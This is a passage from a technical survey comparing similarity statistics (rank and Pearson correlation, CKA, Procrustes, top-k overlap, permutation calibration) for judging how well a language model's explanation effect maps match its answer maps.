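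The choice of statistic does not always change the conclusion of a randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeated the procedure on a newer type of image model with both rank and Pearson correlation. When the researchers randomised the final classification layer, rank correlation fell more steeply, but Pearson correlation also fell below 0.5, so both statistics showed a large change.

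### Unimportant words and rank correlation

In text, the main dispute has been about the many words that hardly affect the prediction. It began with *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), which studied text classifiers whose attention layer gives each word a weight. People often read these weights as an explanation of the prediction. Jain and Wallace used Kendall correlation to compare the weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the size of the gradient and the change in the output when they removed the word.

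In networks that read a text word by word in both directions (BiLSTMs), the mean correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37 for IMDB film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts. In a simpler model that processed each word separately, the mean correlation was about 0.65 for both datasets. Jain and Wallace concluded that attention weights in BiLSTMs do not reliably explain predictions.

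Jain and Wallace acknowledged that irrelevant words could be adding noise to the Kendall correlation. They argued that noise should also have lowered the correlation between the other two measures, which was higher by more than 0.2 on average. Noise is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of attention's lower correlations, but it could still contribute a lot, since attention could be noisier than the other measures for unimportant words. They left open the possibility that attention agrees well with the other measures on the top few words, but did not test it because they saw no obvious way to choose the number of words or to correlate two lists that contain different words.

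*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) dropped Kendall correlation for this reason, calling it misleading because of noise at the bottom of the ranking. It used Pearson correlation and Jensen–Shannon divergence to test a modified BiLSTM whose attention was meant to be more faithful. Agreement with gradients improved by both measures, with Pearson correlation rising by 65% on average and the divergence falling by 17%. These percentages can't be compared directly because the two scales have different zero points.

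In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) also used Kendall correlation but compared more attribution methods. They computed the agreement between LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of Shapley values on 500 texts from each of five datasets. The mean was 0.43 for a BiLSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT, a small transformer. They argued that such agreement is a poor measure of quality, since several different rankings of the words may be equally faithful. For example, if two words contradict each other, neither is clearly more important.

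### Switching from Kendall to Pearson

In *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022) tested the effect of the statistic more directly by computing both Kendall and Pearson correlation on the same maps. They used the same two kinds of model and four of the same attribution methods. Pearson was higher for every pair of methods except one, which agreed perfectly on both statistics. For example, for the BiLSTM on IMDB, DeepLIFT and one of the Shapley approximations had a Kendall correlation of 0.29 and a Pearson correlation of 0.59.

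They argue that Pearson is the better choice, and illustrate this with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." One method gives the first six words scores of 0.01 to 0.06 in rising order, and the other gives them the same scores in falling order. Both give "great" a high score (1.00 and 0.80). The Kendall correlation between the two sets of scores is −0.43, and the Pearson correlation is 0.99.

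But that 0.99 comes entirely from "great". Without it, the Pearson correlation would be −1. This dependence on one word is acceptable if "great" drove the prediction and the rest is noise. In an effect map, though, the dominant cell may only reflect the edit that both maps share.

Higher values don't show that Pearson is the better statistic, either, because the two scales differ. If two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution with Pearson correlation r, their Kendall correlation is

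(2/π) × arcsin(r)

If attribution scores were normally distributed, a Pearson correlation of 0.45 would correspond to a Kendall correlation of 0.30. On SUBJ, a dataset of subjective and objective sentences, DeepLIFT and the Shapley approximation had a Pearson correlation of 0.45 and a Kendall correlation of 0.31, so the different scales of the two statistics could account for the whole gap. On IMDB, the predicted Kendall correlation is 0.40, but the actual figure was 0.29. IMDB reviews are long, so this shortfall fits the idea that unimportant words lower the rank correlation, but there was also a shortfall on TREC, a set of short questions. Attribution scores aren't normally distributed, so these predictions are only a rough guide.

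The choice of statistic also affected a comparison between models. Jukić and colleagues trained some models with a penalty called conicity, which pushes the hidden states of a text's words apart, and tested whether the attribution methods then agreed more. The table gives the average agreement for the BiLSTM.

| Dataset | Kendall, ordinary training | Kendall, with conicity | Pearson, ordinary training | Pearson, with conicity |
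|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| SST | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| TREC | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| IMDB | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

Conicity increased agreement on SST and TREC under both statistics. On SUBJ it lowered the Kendall correlation and raised the Pearson correlation, and on IMDB it did the reverse. The four changes on SUBJ and IMDB are small and may be noise between training runs. Even so, they show that changing the statistic can reverse the sign of a modest difference between models, and some of the differences in Yeo and colleagues' table are similarly modest.

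*Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022) proves that, under its assumptions, a higher cosine between two attribution maps implies a higher expected Kendall correlation. This justifies training a model on the cosine when the goal is a stable ranking. Because the result is about averages, one pair of maps can still have a higher cosine but a lower Kendall correlation than another pair.

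*Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) found that Kendall correlation was consistently lower than Spearman correlation on images altered by an attacker, and that Kendall matched visual inspection better. Kendall values are usually closer to zero than Spearman values on the same data, so a threshold chosen for one is unsuitable for the other.

### How different is different?

In their second experiment, Jain and Wallace searched for attention weights that were as different as possible from the original ones, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, but left the prediction almost unchanged. They often found weights with a divergence near the maximum, which is 0.69 with natural logarithms, as they used, and 1 with base-2 logarithms.

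Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to this experiment. Jain and Wallace gave no baseline for how much attention weights normally vary, and they altered the weights separately for each text instead of training a model to produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same network from eight random starting points and measured the divergence between the resulting attention maps. On SST, a set of film-review sentences, the maps were very similar. On a task about diagnosing diabetes from hospital records, retraining alone substantially changed the maps for negative cases, so a large divergence is less surprising on this task than on SST.

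They also trained complete models to make the same predictions with different attention. These reached average divergences of 0.41 to 0.51 without losing accuracy. So alternative attention maps exist, but Jain and Wallace's method exaggerated how different they can be.

### Counting only the top features

Top-k measures avoid the noise from unimportant words, but they can give very different values. Krishna and colleagues applied their agreement measures to six attribution methods on a classifier of news articles, with k = 11, about a quarter of the words in an average text. For two gradient methods, the fraction of shared top words was 0.61. For most pairs of methods, the fraction of top words that had the same rank in both was below 0.1.

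The second figure also has a much lower chance level, so it shows less disagreement than it appears to. For a 44-word text, two random rankings would share about 25% of their top 11 words and have the same word in about 2% of the top 11 positions.

The two measures also respond differently to k. On the criminal-defendant data, same-position agreement fell as k rose, whereas plain overlap must eventually rise. But the choice of measure did not affect which methods agreed. Across all measures, values of k and models tested on those data, plain gradients agreed strongly with a smoothed version of themselves, and gradient-times-input agreed with integrated gradients.

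Requiring matching signs made little difference in the one comparison that Krishna and colleagues report in full. They split photographs into regions and compared LIME with an estimate of Shapley values. The two methods shared 95% of their top regions. This fell to 92% when the signs also had to match, 85% when the ranks had to match, and 82% when both did. At the level of single pixels, two gradient methods had a rank correlation of 0.001. That comparison also used different methods, so the smaller units may not explain the low correlation.

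In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou altered images slightly, while keeping the predicted label the same, to see how much the attribution maps would change. They tested 512 photographs with random noise and with two attacks. One attack lowered the scores of the most important pixels, and the other shifted the map's centre of mass, which is the average pixel location weighted by importance.

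Random noise alone reduced the overlap of the top 1,000 pixels to below 30%, although it did not substantially alter the map's overall shape. The importance had mostly moved between nearby pixels, which top-k overlap counts as complete misses. The two deliberate attacks had similar effects on top-1,000 overlap and Spearman correlation, but the centre-of-mass attack changed the maps more visibly. Of the three statistics, the shift in the centre of mass tracked the visible change best. Integrated gradients was the most stable attribution method by all three.

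*Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) ran a text version of this experiment. It replaced negative Spearman correlations with zero before averaging, and measured overlap among the top half of the words. Both choices raise the score expected by chance. For two unrelated rankings of a 19-word sentence, the average correlation after this replacement would be about 0.09 instead of 0, and the expected overlap would be about 0.5.

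### Recent studies of language models

Studies from 2026 use similar statistics, often several at once. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) uses Spearman, Kendall and rank-biased overlap to compare ways of tracing a model's output to its training documents. Rank-biased overlap compares two lists at every depth and gives more weight to the top. The experimenter doesn't have to pick a single k, but still has to choose how quickly the weight declines.

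*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), which covers tables and images, instead reports the overlap for the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of features. *XU-RS* (2026) checks whether repeated attributions for a Llama model agree. It requires a median Spearman correlation of at least 0.90 between rankings of whole sections of the prompt, agreement on the most important answer option in 80% of cases, and a 75% overlap among the top 20 tokens. *XU-RS* warns that meeting these thresholds doesn't establish that the attributions are meaningful.

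*LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026) offers one answer to Jain and Wallace's problem of lists with different members. It compares the top features of a language model and a conventional classifier on medical data. It ranks any feature missing from a list just below that list's last place, then computes Kendall correlation. This treats a missing feature as a strong disagreement. Two top-five lists with nothing in common get −0.71 with the tie-corrected formula, even if there are hundreds of features to choose from and two random lists would usually share none.

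*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tests whether attributions from one language model can stand in for another's. Squared Pearson correlation was slightly higher than Spearman correlation, because attributions near zero made the ranks unstable. Squaring lowers any correlation between 0 and 1, so the unsquared Pearson correlation exceeded Spearman by more. But when the researchers compared the size of each perturbation with the unsigned attributions, the Spearman correlation was 0.49 and the squared Pearson correlation was 0.11 (a Pearson correlation of 0.33).

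Since Admoni and colleagues also found higher Spearman correlations than cosines, there is no general rule about which family gives higher values.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scores features inside a language model instead of input words, so its scores are closer to effect maps. It used 116 features for a sentiment task, taken from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state into simpler features. The Spearman correlation of the absolute scores was strong between two gradient-based methods and moderate between those methods and Shapley values. Because the scores are absolute, these correlations don't show whether the methods agreed on the sign of each feature's score.

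### Adding a layer axis

Most of these studies compare different attribution methods applied to the same prediction, whereas CaF applies one method to two different outputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement between methods is informative only if they share the same output measure, baseline and way of altering the input, because otherwise they measure different things. Answer and explanation maps made with the same edit and the same output measure avoid most of this problem. The typical agreement between two attribution methods, such as Neely and colleagues' 0.11, is therefore no guide to how high a CaF score should be.

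Unimportant cells should cause the same problem as unimportant words, and it may be worse. A film review in the IMDB set averages 179 words, while an effect map with 40 positions and 30 layers has 1,200 cells.

Top-k overlap is harder to apply to causal effect maps, because one important token can occupy many cells. Suppose restoring an edited token has almost the same large effect at each of the first 12 layers, for both the answer and the explanation. The top ten cells of both maps will then all belong to that token. If noise determines which ten of the 12 cells are included, the expected overlap is 0.83, regardless of how the explanation depends on other tokens. An experimenter could avoid this by ranking tokens by their largest effect at any layer, but the result would no longer show whether the layers match.

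Ghorbani and colleagues' finding about nearby pixels probably applies to neighbouring layers. For each token, the centre of mass could be the average layer, weighted by effect. Like earth mover's distance, it would treat effects in nearby layers as similar, but it would not detect differences in spread. For example, an answer that depends equally on layers 5 and 25 has the same average layer as an explanation that depends only on layer 15. Averaging over token positions makes less sense, because the word halfway between two important words may have no effect.

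## Experiments on statistics for comparing representations

Nobody knows in advance how similar two attribution maps should be, so when Kendall and Pearson correlations disagree, we can't tell from the data which is right. Researchers who study hidden states partly solve this problem by changing a network in a way that clearly does or doesn't matter, then checking whether the statistic changes. Their experiments compare representations, which are tables with one row per input and one column per neuron. None of them uses effect maps, so any conclusion this section draws from them about effect maps is an inference.

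### Sensitivity and specificity

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) calls a statistic sensitive if it responds to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific if it is unaffected by other changes. The paper tests CKA, Procrustes distance and projection-weighted CCA, which gives more weight to the CCA directions that account for more of the data.

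To test specificity, they compared BERT language models that differed only in their random seed. Layer 7 of one model should resemble layer 7 of another, but the two were further apart under projection-weighted CCA than layer 7 was from any other layer of its own network. CKA did better, placing the other network's layer 7 closer than layers 4 and 10 of the same network. Procrustes performed between the two and could only distinguish layers that were four or five layers apart.

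To test sensitivity, they deleted a layer's principal components, the directions in which its states vary, starting with those along which the states vary least. They then measured probing accuracy, which here is how well a simple linear classifier can judge whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative using only the remaining information. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the usual distance between two networks with different seeds.

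In BERT's last layer, probing accuracy started at 80%, and guessing would give 50%.

| Statistic | Components deleted before it registers a change | Probing accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

So the statistic that failed the seed test was the most sensitive to deletion, and CKA missed a large loss of information.

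Ding and colleagues trace CKA's failure to its formula. Suppose two representations vary in the same directions, with strengths s in one and t in the other. Then

CKA = Σs²t² / (√Σs⁴ × √Σt⁴)

The fourth powers let the strongest directions dominate CKA. For example, if a table has four directions with strengths 10, 3, 3 and 3, deleting the last three removes 21% of the variance, but CKA between the original and the reduced table is still 0.99. The squared Procrustes distance between them, after both are rescaled to the same norm, is 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 2.

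The similar problem in effect maps is probably that a few large cells hide differences elsewhere. Suppose the answer map has one cell of 0.50 and 20 cells of 0.05, while the explanation map has only the large cell. Then 20 of the 21 states that affect the answer have no effect on the explanation, and those 20 account for two thirds of the total effect on the answer. The cosine similarity is still 0.91. If the map has 30 positions and each small effect has its own token and layer, CKA is above 0.99. Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.46, which shows the difference much more clearly.

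### Comparing distances with behaviour

The seed test assumes that the random seed doesn't matter, which is only partly true. Ding and colleagues examined 100 BERT models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network with different seeds. The models performed similarly on familiar data, but their accuracy on a set of deliberately misleading sentence pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%.

They therefore replaced the two intuitive tests with a more general one. They took the most accurate representation as a reference, measured every other representation's distance from it, and checked whether larger distances went with larger differences in accuracy. The table gives some of the Spearman correlations for language models.

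| What varied | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and components deleted | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Final-training seed | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Both training seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Both training seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

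Projection-weighted CCA did best in the third row, so some of its sensitivity to the seed reflected real differences in behaviour. None of the three statistics did well in the last two rows. Ding and colleagues favour Procrustes because it was usually close to the best, but its average across the language tests (0.58) was only slightly higher than CKA's (0.56) and projection-weighted CCA's (0.54).

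A similar problem would arise with effect maps. Whether a statistic that ignores shifts between layers seems specific or insensitive depends on whether those shifts are harmless. The experimenter has to decide whether they are before interpreting the test.

*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) tests statistics against behaviour by resetting single layers of a network, either to their values before training or to new random values, and comparing how well each statistic predicts the resulting accuracy. CKA told the two kinds of reset apart but predicted accuracy less well than Jensen–Shannon divergence or a measure of disagreement between activations.

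*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found that networks with very similar representations almost always performed similarly, but networks with dissimilar representations often did too. If the same is true of effect maps, that would support Atkinson and colleagues' view that a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

### Moving points without changing behaviour

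*Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) showed that CKA can drop sharply even when a network's behaviour stays the same. A layer's states can vary in directions that the next layer's weights cancel out. Moving some of the states along such a direction doesn't change the output, but it changes the distances between rows, which CKA depends on.

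They worked out what happens when a group of inputs moves very far in one direction. CKA between the original table and the altered copy approaches

ρ / (1 − ρ) × |m|² / (average of |x|²) × √D

Here ρ is the group's share of the inputs, m is the group's average state before the move, and x runs over all the states, after subtracting each column's mean. D is the effective number of dimensions in which the states vary. If the group is a single typical input out of 10,000 and D is 100, CKA approaches 0.001, even though the other 9,999 rows do not change.

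One experiment used a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. Moving the states of one whole class lowered CKA to nearly zero, yet a single linear classifier could still sort both the original and the altered states with over 90% accuracy. Moving just one image's state also made CKA very low, though that state had to be moved much further.

Next, they retrained the network to produce CKA values they chose while keeping its outputs the same. They made the first and last layers look highly similar, and accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.4%. They also made the grid of CKA values between layers resemble a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, with accuracy never below 85.3%. In one of the retrained networks, training had moved a group of states from a single class, much as their theory suggests.

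CKA can also overstate similarity. Davari and colleagues compared the early layers of a normally trained network, a network trained on random labels and an untrained network. The CKA values were high, even though the networks' image filters were drastically different and not equally useful.

Davari and colleagues recommend using several statistics and saying what kind of similarity each one measures. They don't argue for abandoning CKA, and they accept that some of these changes may not occur in many applications.

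Only part of this problem seems to apply to effect maps. Hidden states can contain information that the network never uses, but each cell of an effect map is a measured change in the output, so moving a row of the map requires changing how the output responds to patching.

The sensitivity to a single row should remain, though. Suppose two maps agree at 29 of 30 token positions, but the remaining token has an enormous effect on the explanation and only a typical effect on the answer. With D at 4, the formula gives a CKA of about 0.07, and the cosine would also fall, to 0.18 at most. A low score is correct if the token supplied a reason that played little part in the answer, but misleading if restoring the token only helped the model phrase its explanation.

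### Duplicates, noise and very large values

Yamins and Nayebi prove that two networks can compute the same function and still have a CKA near zero. This can happen when the networks duplicate different features. Suppose both compute two unrelated features of equal strength, but the first has 100 copies of feature 1 and one copy of feature 2, while the second has the reverse. Their CKA is 0.02, because each network's duplicated feature dominates its Gram matrix.

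Effect maps probably contain something like duplication, because a token fills many cells if restoring its state works equally well at many layers. Cosine and CKA would both give such a token more weight than one with an equally large effect at only one layer, even if the model depends on both equally.

Noise can also lower the similarity score of representations that match. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives an upper limit on CKA of about √(k/P) when one of two otherwise identical representations also contains strong, irrelevant noise. Here k is the number of dimensions in the shared part and P is the number of inputs. With four shared dimensions and 1,000 inputs, CKA is at most about 0.06. Noise from patching could lower a faithful explanation's score in the same way.

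Very large activations are a related problem. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) compared the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5 before and after training. CKA fell from 0.81–0.82 to 0.013–0.015, and Procrustes similarity fell from 0.95 to 0.11–0.12. But mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, which checks whether each input has the same closest neighbours in both models, rose from 0.05–0.06 to 0.18–0.30.

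Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the reversal to a few dimensions with very large values in the trained models. That may explain the low scores after training. The high scores before training could instead come from the small sample, because the comparison used only 24 pairs of words or concepts, and CKA is inflated when a table has few rows and hundreds of columns. Only this pair of models had a full set of scores from before training.

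An experimenter could apply nearest-neighbour overlap to effect maps by describing each token by its effects across the layers, then checking whether it has the same nearest neighbours in both maps. The result would be less sensitive to a single cell with a very large effect. But most tokens have effects close to zero, so noise would probably determine many of their neighbours, as it does their ranks in rank correlation.

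Neighbour overlap can also disagree with CKA when there is no noise. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that two representations can rank all distances between inputs in the same order, and so pass a neighbour-overlap test, but fail a CKA test because the distances are stretched differently. Measuring effects in probability instead of logits might stretch effect maps in a similar way.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests whether a high similarity score confirms a proposed match between two sets of hidden states. The experimenters fitted a linear map from one set to the other, then randomly rotated the map to destroy the match. R², which measures how well the map predicts states it wasn't fitted to, fell to about −0.96. CKA stayed the same because it doesn't use the map.

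In Pythia language models, a test that required either R² or CKA to exceed 0.5 accepted 12 of 20 false maps. A second test altered a state in one model, used the map to transfer the change to the other model, and checked whether both outputs changed in the same way. It rejected all 20 false maps and accepted the genuine map in all four setups.

The closest equivalent for effect maps is shuffling the layers of an explanation map, which CKA with positions as rows can't detect either.

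### No overall winner in the ReSi benchmark

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest benchmark comparison. It applies 24 statistics to language, image and graph networks, using 14 network designs and seven datasets. Two of its six tests check whether the statistics track differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three check whether they can separate groups of networks trained differently, and the last checks whether similarity scores fall as layers get farther apart.

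No statistic did best overall. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, a form of neighbour overlap that few researchers had used for this purpose, did best for images. Procrustes always ranked in the top half.

One of Klabunde and colleagues' tests comes close to the question of faithfulness, because it measures how well a statistic can distinguish networks that rely on different features. They added artificial clues about the correct label to the training data and varied how often the clues were right. A good statistic should rate networks as more similar if their clues were equally reliable. In the published BERT example, CKA scored 0.38 and three neighbour-based statistics each scored 0.64, where 1 is perfect separation. CKA scored 1.00 in the image example. So even the statistic that did best on language overall did poorly on this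 test in at least one case. Similarly, the statistic that does best overall on effect maps could still be poor at identifying which states the answer and the explanation share.

Rescaling the data also affected the results. ReSi includes two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they first rescale each table to the same overall size. At separating BERT models trained on correct labels from those trained on partly or fully random labels, the version with rescaling scored 0.49 and the version without it scored 0.86. Rescaling did better at tracking differences in a graph network's predictions, with a correlation of 0.63 compared with −0.18 without it. Cosine always removes the overall strength of an effect map, which these results suggest could help in some comparisons and hurt in others.

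ReSi uses only the last hidden layer in every test except the one that compares layers, and Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully control what the networks learn. They suggest that future tests could use explanations to establish which features a network relies on, provided the explanations are faithful. Using such tests to choose a statistic for measuring faithfulness would be circular. Despite these limits, researchers still use ReSi to assess new statistics, as in *From Layers to Networks* (2026).

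Other comparisons have produced different rankings. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment that deleted neurons from image networks. Procrustes and CKA tracked the resulting changes in behaviour better than CCA did. *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) compares RSA with regression on simulated data and finds that neither is always better for model selection.

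Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, tested how well statistics separate 35 image networks into families, such as convolutional networks and transformers. They scored each statistic by subtracting the average similarity between families from the average within them, then dividing by the typical spread of the similarity values. RSA scored 3.95, soft matching (which pairs up individual neurons) 3.59, Procrustes 3.03 and unrestricted linear prediction 2.02. In their longer paper, *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025), linear CKA scored 3.91, and a combination of several statistics separated the families more sharply than any single one.

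Among the three methods that fit one network's neurons to another's, those that allowed fewer adjustments did better. Effect maps need no fitting because their cells already correspond, which favours comparing them cell by cell. But RSA, which ignores the pairing of neurons, did best, so limiting adjustments isn't all that matters. Wu and colleagues also warn that their test relies on human intuition about which networks should be alike.

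### Conclusions that survive a change of statistic

Sometimes the choice of statistic makes little difference to the conclusion. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025), in *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization*, studied brain recordings of eight people looking at photographs of natural scenes. They used RSA with Pearson correlation to find regions that organised the photographs similarly in different people. They found two routes from the early visual areas, one towards regions that respond to scene layout and the other towards regions that respond to people and animals.

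They then repeated the main analyses with two other statistics. With Spearman correlation, the brain regions' similarity scores correlated at 0.99 with the original scores. With debiased CKA, the correlation was 0.91, and both routes still appeared.

CKA did change some details. It made the region that responds to people and animals look more similar across individuals, relative to the early visual areas. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla attribute this to CKA's emphasis on a few dominant dimensions. They also note that CKA can't show when two patterns are opposed. Their original analysis had found slightly negative similarity between language models and some visual regions, which CKA would have missed.

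*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) tests whether image networks that look similar on one dataset also look similar on others. The networks' training objective was a main influence on this consistency, both with linear CKA and with a version of CKA that focuses on inputs that are close together.

Repeating an analysis with several statistics is a less informative robustness check if the statistics are nearly the same. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) relates the similarity of language models' representations to their behaviour when they interact. On one dataset, the estimated effect was between 0.125 and 0.132 with all four statistics, but all four were versions of CKA and could miss the same differences between representations.

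The brain study's conclusion was about a broad pattern across many regions, so it could hold even though CKA changed the scores of individual regions. Similarly, a broad finding about effect maps, such as that answers and explanations agree more on tokens than on layers, has a good chance of holding when one statistic that compares both is replaced with another. A difference of a few hundredths between two models' CaF scores is much more likely to depend on the choice of cosine as the statistic.

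## Baselines and permutation nulls for effect maps

Zero is the wrong baseline for the cosine between an answer map and an explanation map, partly because both maps come from the same edit. A language model's architecture also determines the values of some cells before the model writes any explanation. A fair baseline must come from maps that share this structure. There are several ways to construct one, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of maps.

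### Cells that the architecture fixes

If the edit changes a single token, restoring that token's embedding (the list of numbers that enters the first layer) undoes the edit, so the cell for that embedding equals each map's total effect. Restoring any other token's embedding does nothing, because both prompts have the same token there. If the maps include embeddings, the embedding column is therefore the same in both maps, up to a multiplying factor.

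The cells just above are nearly fixed. In Yeo and colleagues' equations, attention at each layer reads the states of the layer below. When the experimenter restores the edited token's state at layer 1, later tokens have already attended to its altered embedding once, so the restoration misses only what they took from that embedding. The effect will usually stay close to the total for a few layers, then fall as later tokens attend to more of the altered states.

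The model uses a final-layer state only to predict the next token. In the answer map, every final-layer cell is therefore zero except at the position that predicts the answer, where the cell equals the total effect. The explanation comes later in the text, so in its map even that cell is zero. If the maps include that position, they differ there because of the architecture, however faithful the explanation is.

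An experimenter could leave out the embeddings and the final layer, but no clear boundary separates fixed cells from nearly fixed ones. Edits that change several tokens, like those in ComVE, make the boundary even less clear, because restoring one token undoes only part of the edit. The experimenter could instead keep the shared structure and measure how much similarity it produces.

### Calibrating a score against shuffled pairings

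Gröger and colleagues developed a general way to do this for hidden states. Two networks process the same n inputs, so row 1 of each table belongs to input 1, and so on. The procedure is a permutation test, which breaks the pairing at random and records the scores that remain:

1. Compute the observed score, s.
2. Shuffle the rows of one table and compute the score again. Do this K times.
3. Sort all K + 1 scores, including the observed one, from lowest to highest. The critical value τ is the score at place (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up, where α is the accepted rate of false positives. With 200 shuffles and α = 0.05, it is the 191st of 201 scores.
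4. Compute the p-value, (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as s) / (K + 1). The added 1 counts the observed pairing, so the p-value can't be zero. With 200 shuffles, the lowest possible value is about 0.005.
5. Rescale the score:

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (maximum possible score − τ), or 0 if this is negative

In an invented example, model 1 has a raw score of 0.40 and a critical value of 0.10, while model 2 has a raw score of 0.45 and a critical value of 0.40. The maximum score is 1, so their calibrated scores are 0.30 / 0.90 = 0.33 and 0.05 / 0.60 = 0.08. Model 2 has the higher raw score but the lower calibrated score, because its raw score is only 0.05 above the critical value from its shuffled pairings.

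In simulations with unrelated tables, the procedure detected a similarity no more than 5% of the time. Calibrated CKA was also close to the debiased CKA of Murphy and colleagues, without needing a formula specific to CKA. The critical value stabilized after about 50 shuffles, and Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200. They also tried expressing each score as a number of standard deviations above the null distribution's mean, but this distorted the results when the null distribution was skewed.

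A calibrated score is zero for any similarity up to a critical value in the upper tail of the null distribution, so calibrating each question before averaging can hide a consistent difference. Suppose unrelated pairs of maps have a mean cosine of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and each of 100 explanations has a cosine of 0.40. The critical value for a single question is about 0.46, so all 100 calibrated scores are zero, and so is their average. The mean cosine of 100 unrelated pairs varies much less, and its critical value is about 0.32, so averaging first and then calibrating gives 0.12.

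The test remains valid for an average, or any other summary, if the experimenter recomputes that summary in every shuffle. Gröger and colleagues do this for the maximum. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances of a high score by luck. With unrelated tables, the highest CKA was systematically higher for networks with 128 layers than for those with two.

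To correct for the inflation that comes from picking the best layer pair, the experimenter applies the same shuffle to all layers of one network, records the highest score over all layer pairs, and repeats. The observed maximum must then exceed these shuffled maximums. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then picking the best still inflates the result. A study of effect maps would need the same correction if it shifted the explanation map up or down by a few layers and kept the best match.

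### What calibration did to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that more capable networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even if one learns from text and another from images. Gröger and colleagues repeated the main test with 1,024 captioned images and 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model. For each statistic, they took the score from each model pair's best layer pair and correlated these scores with the language models' capability.

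| Statistic | Correlation with capability, raw scores | Correlation with capability, calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (fewer model pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Calibration removed much of the trend, but all 204 pairs were still more similar than chance, on both global statistics and neighbour overlap. Debiased CKA still had a correlation of 0.65 before calibration, presumably because debiasing corrects each CKA value but doesn't correct for choosing the best layer pair. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are close neighbours, not on the overall arrangement of the inputs.

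*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global statistic that ignores exact distances. It builds a minimum spanning tree for each network, which is the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs, and measures the fraction of links that the two networks share. After the same calibration, with 500 shuffles, this score also tended to rise with capability, and its Spearman correlation with calibrated neighbour overlap was 0.97 across the 204 pairs.

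Next, they required the distances to agree too, by giving each shared link or neighbour the weight

weight = exp(−|difference in log distance| / t)

A smaller t is stricter. If two distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.39 at t = 0.1 and below 0.0001 at t = 0.01. At t = 0.1, the average calibrated score fell to 39% of its original value for neighbours and 35% for spanning trees, and at t = 0.01 it fell to about 6% for both. Much of this fall is expected because the weights can only lower a raw score. The rise with capability also flattened for both local and global statistics, which is better evidence.

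So the original contrast seems to have depended more on whether a statistic uses distances than on whether it is local. Both teams used the same calibration, which gives a statistic a sound zero point but can't show which of its properties is responsible for a result. Cosine and top-k overlap also differ in more than one way, so if they disagreed about effect maps after calibration, finding the reason would take a similar follow-up.

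### What to shuffle in an effect map

Neither team calibrated effect maps, and it is less obvious what to shuffle in an effect map. In an invented example, two maps each have 20 token positions and 12 layers. In both, the edited token has an effect in layers 1 to 5. In layers 6 to 10, the answer depends on one other token and the explanation depends on a different one. All the effects are equal. Half of each map's active cells match, so the cosine is 0.5, and all of the agreement comes from the edit.

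- Shuffling all 240 cells of the explanation map produces a cosine of 0.5 or more about once in 110,000 shuffles.
- Shuffling token positions, while keeping each token's effects across the layers together, produces it about once in 10 shuffles. It happens when the edited token lands back in its own place or the explanation's other token lands on the answer's.
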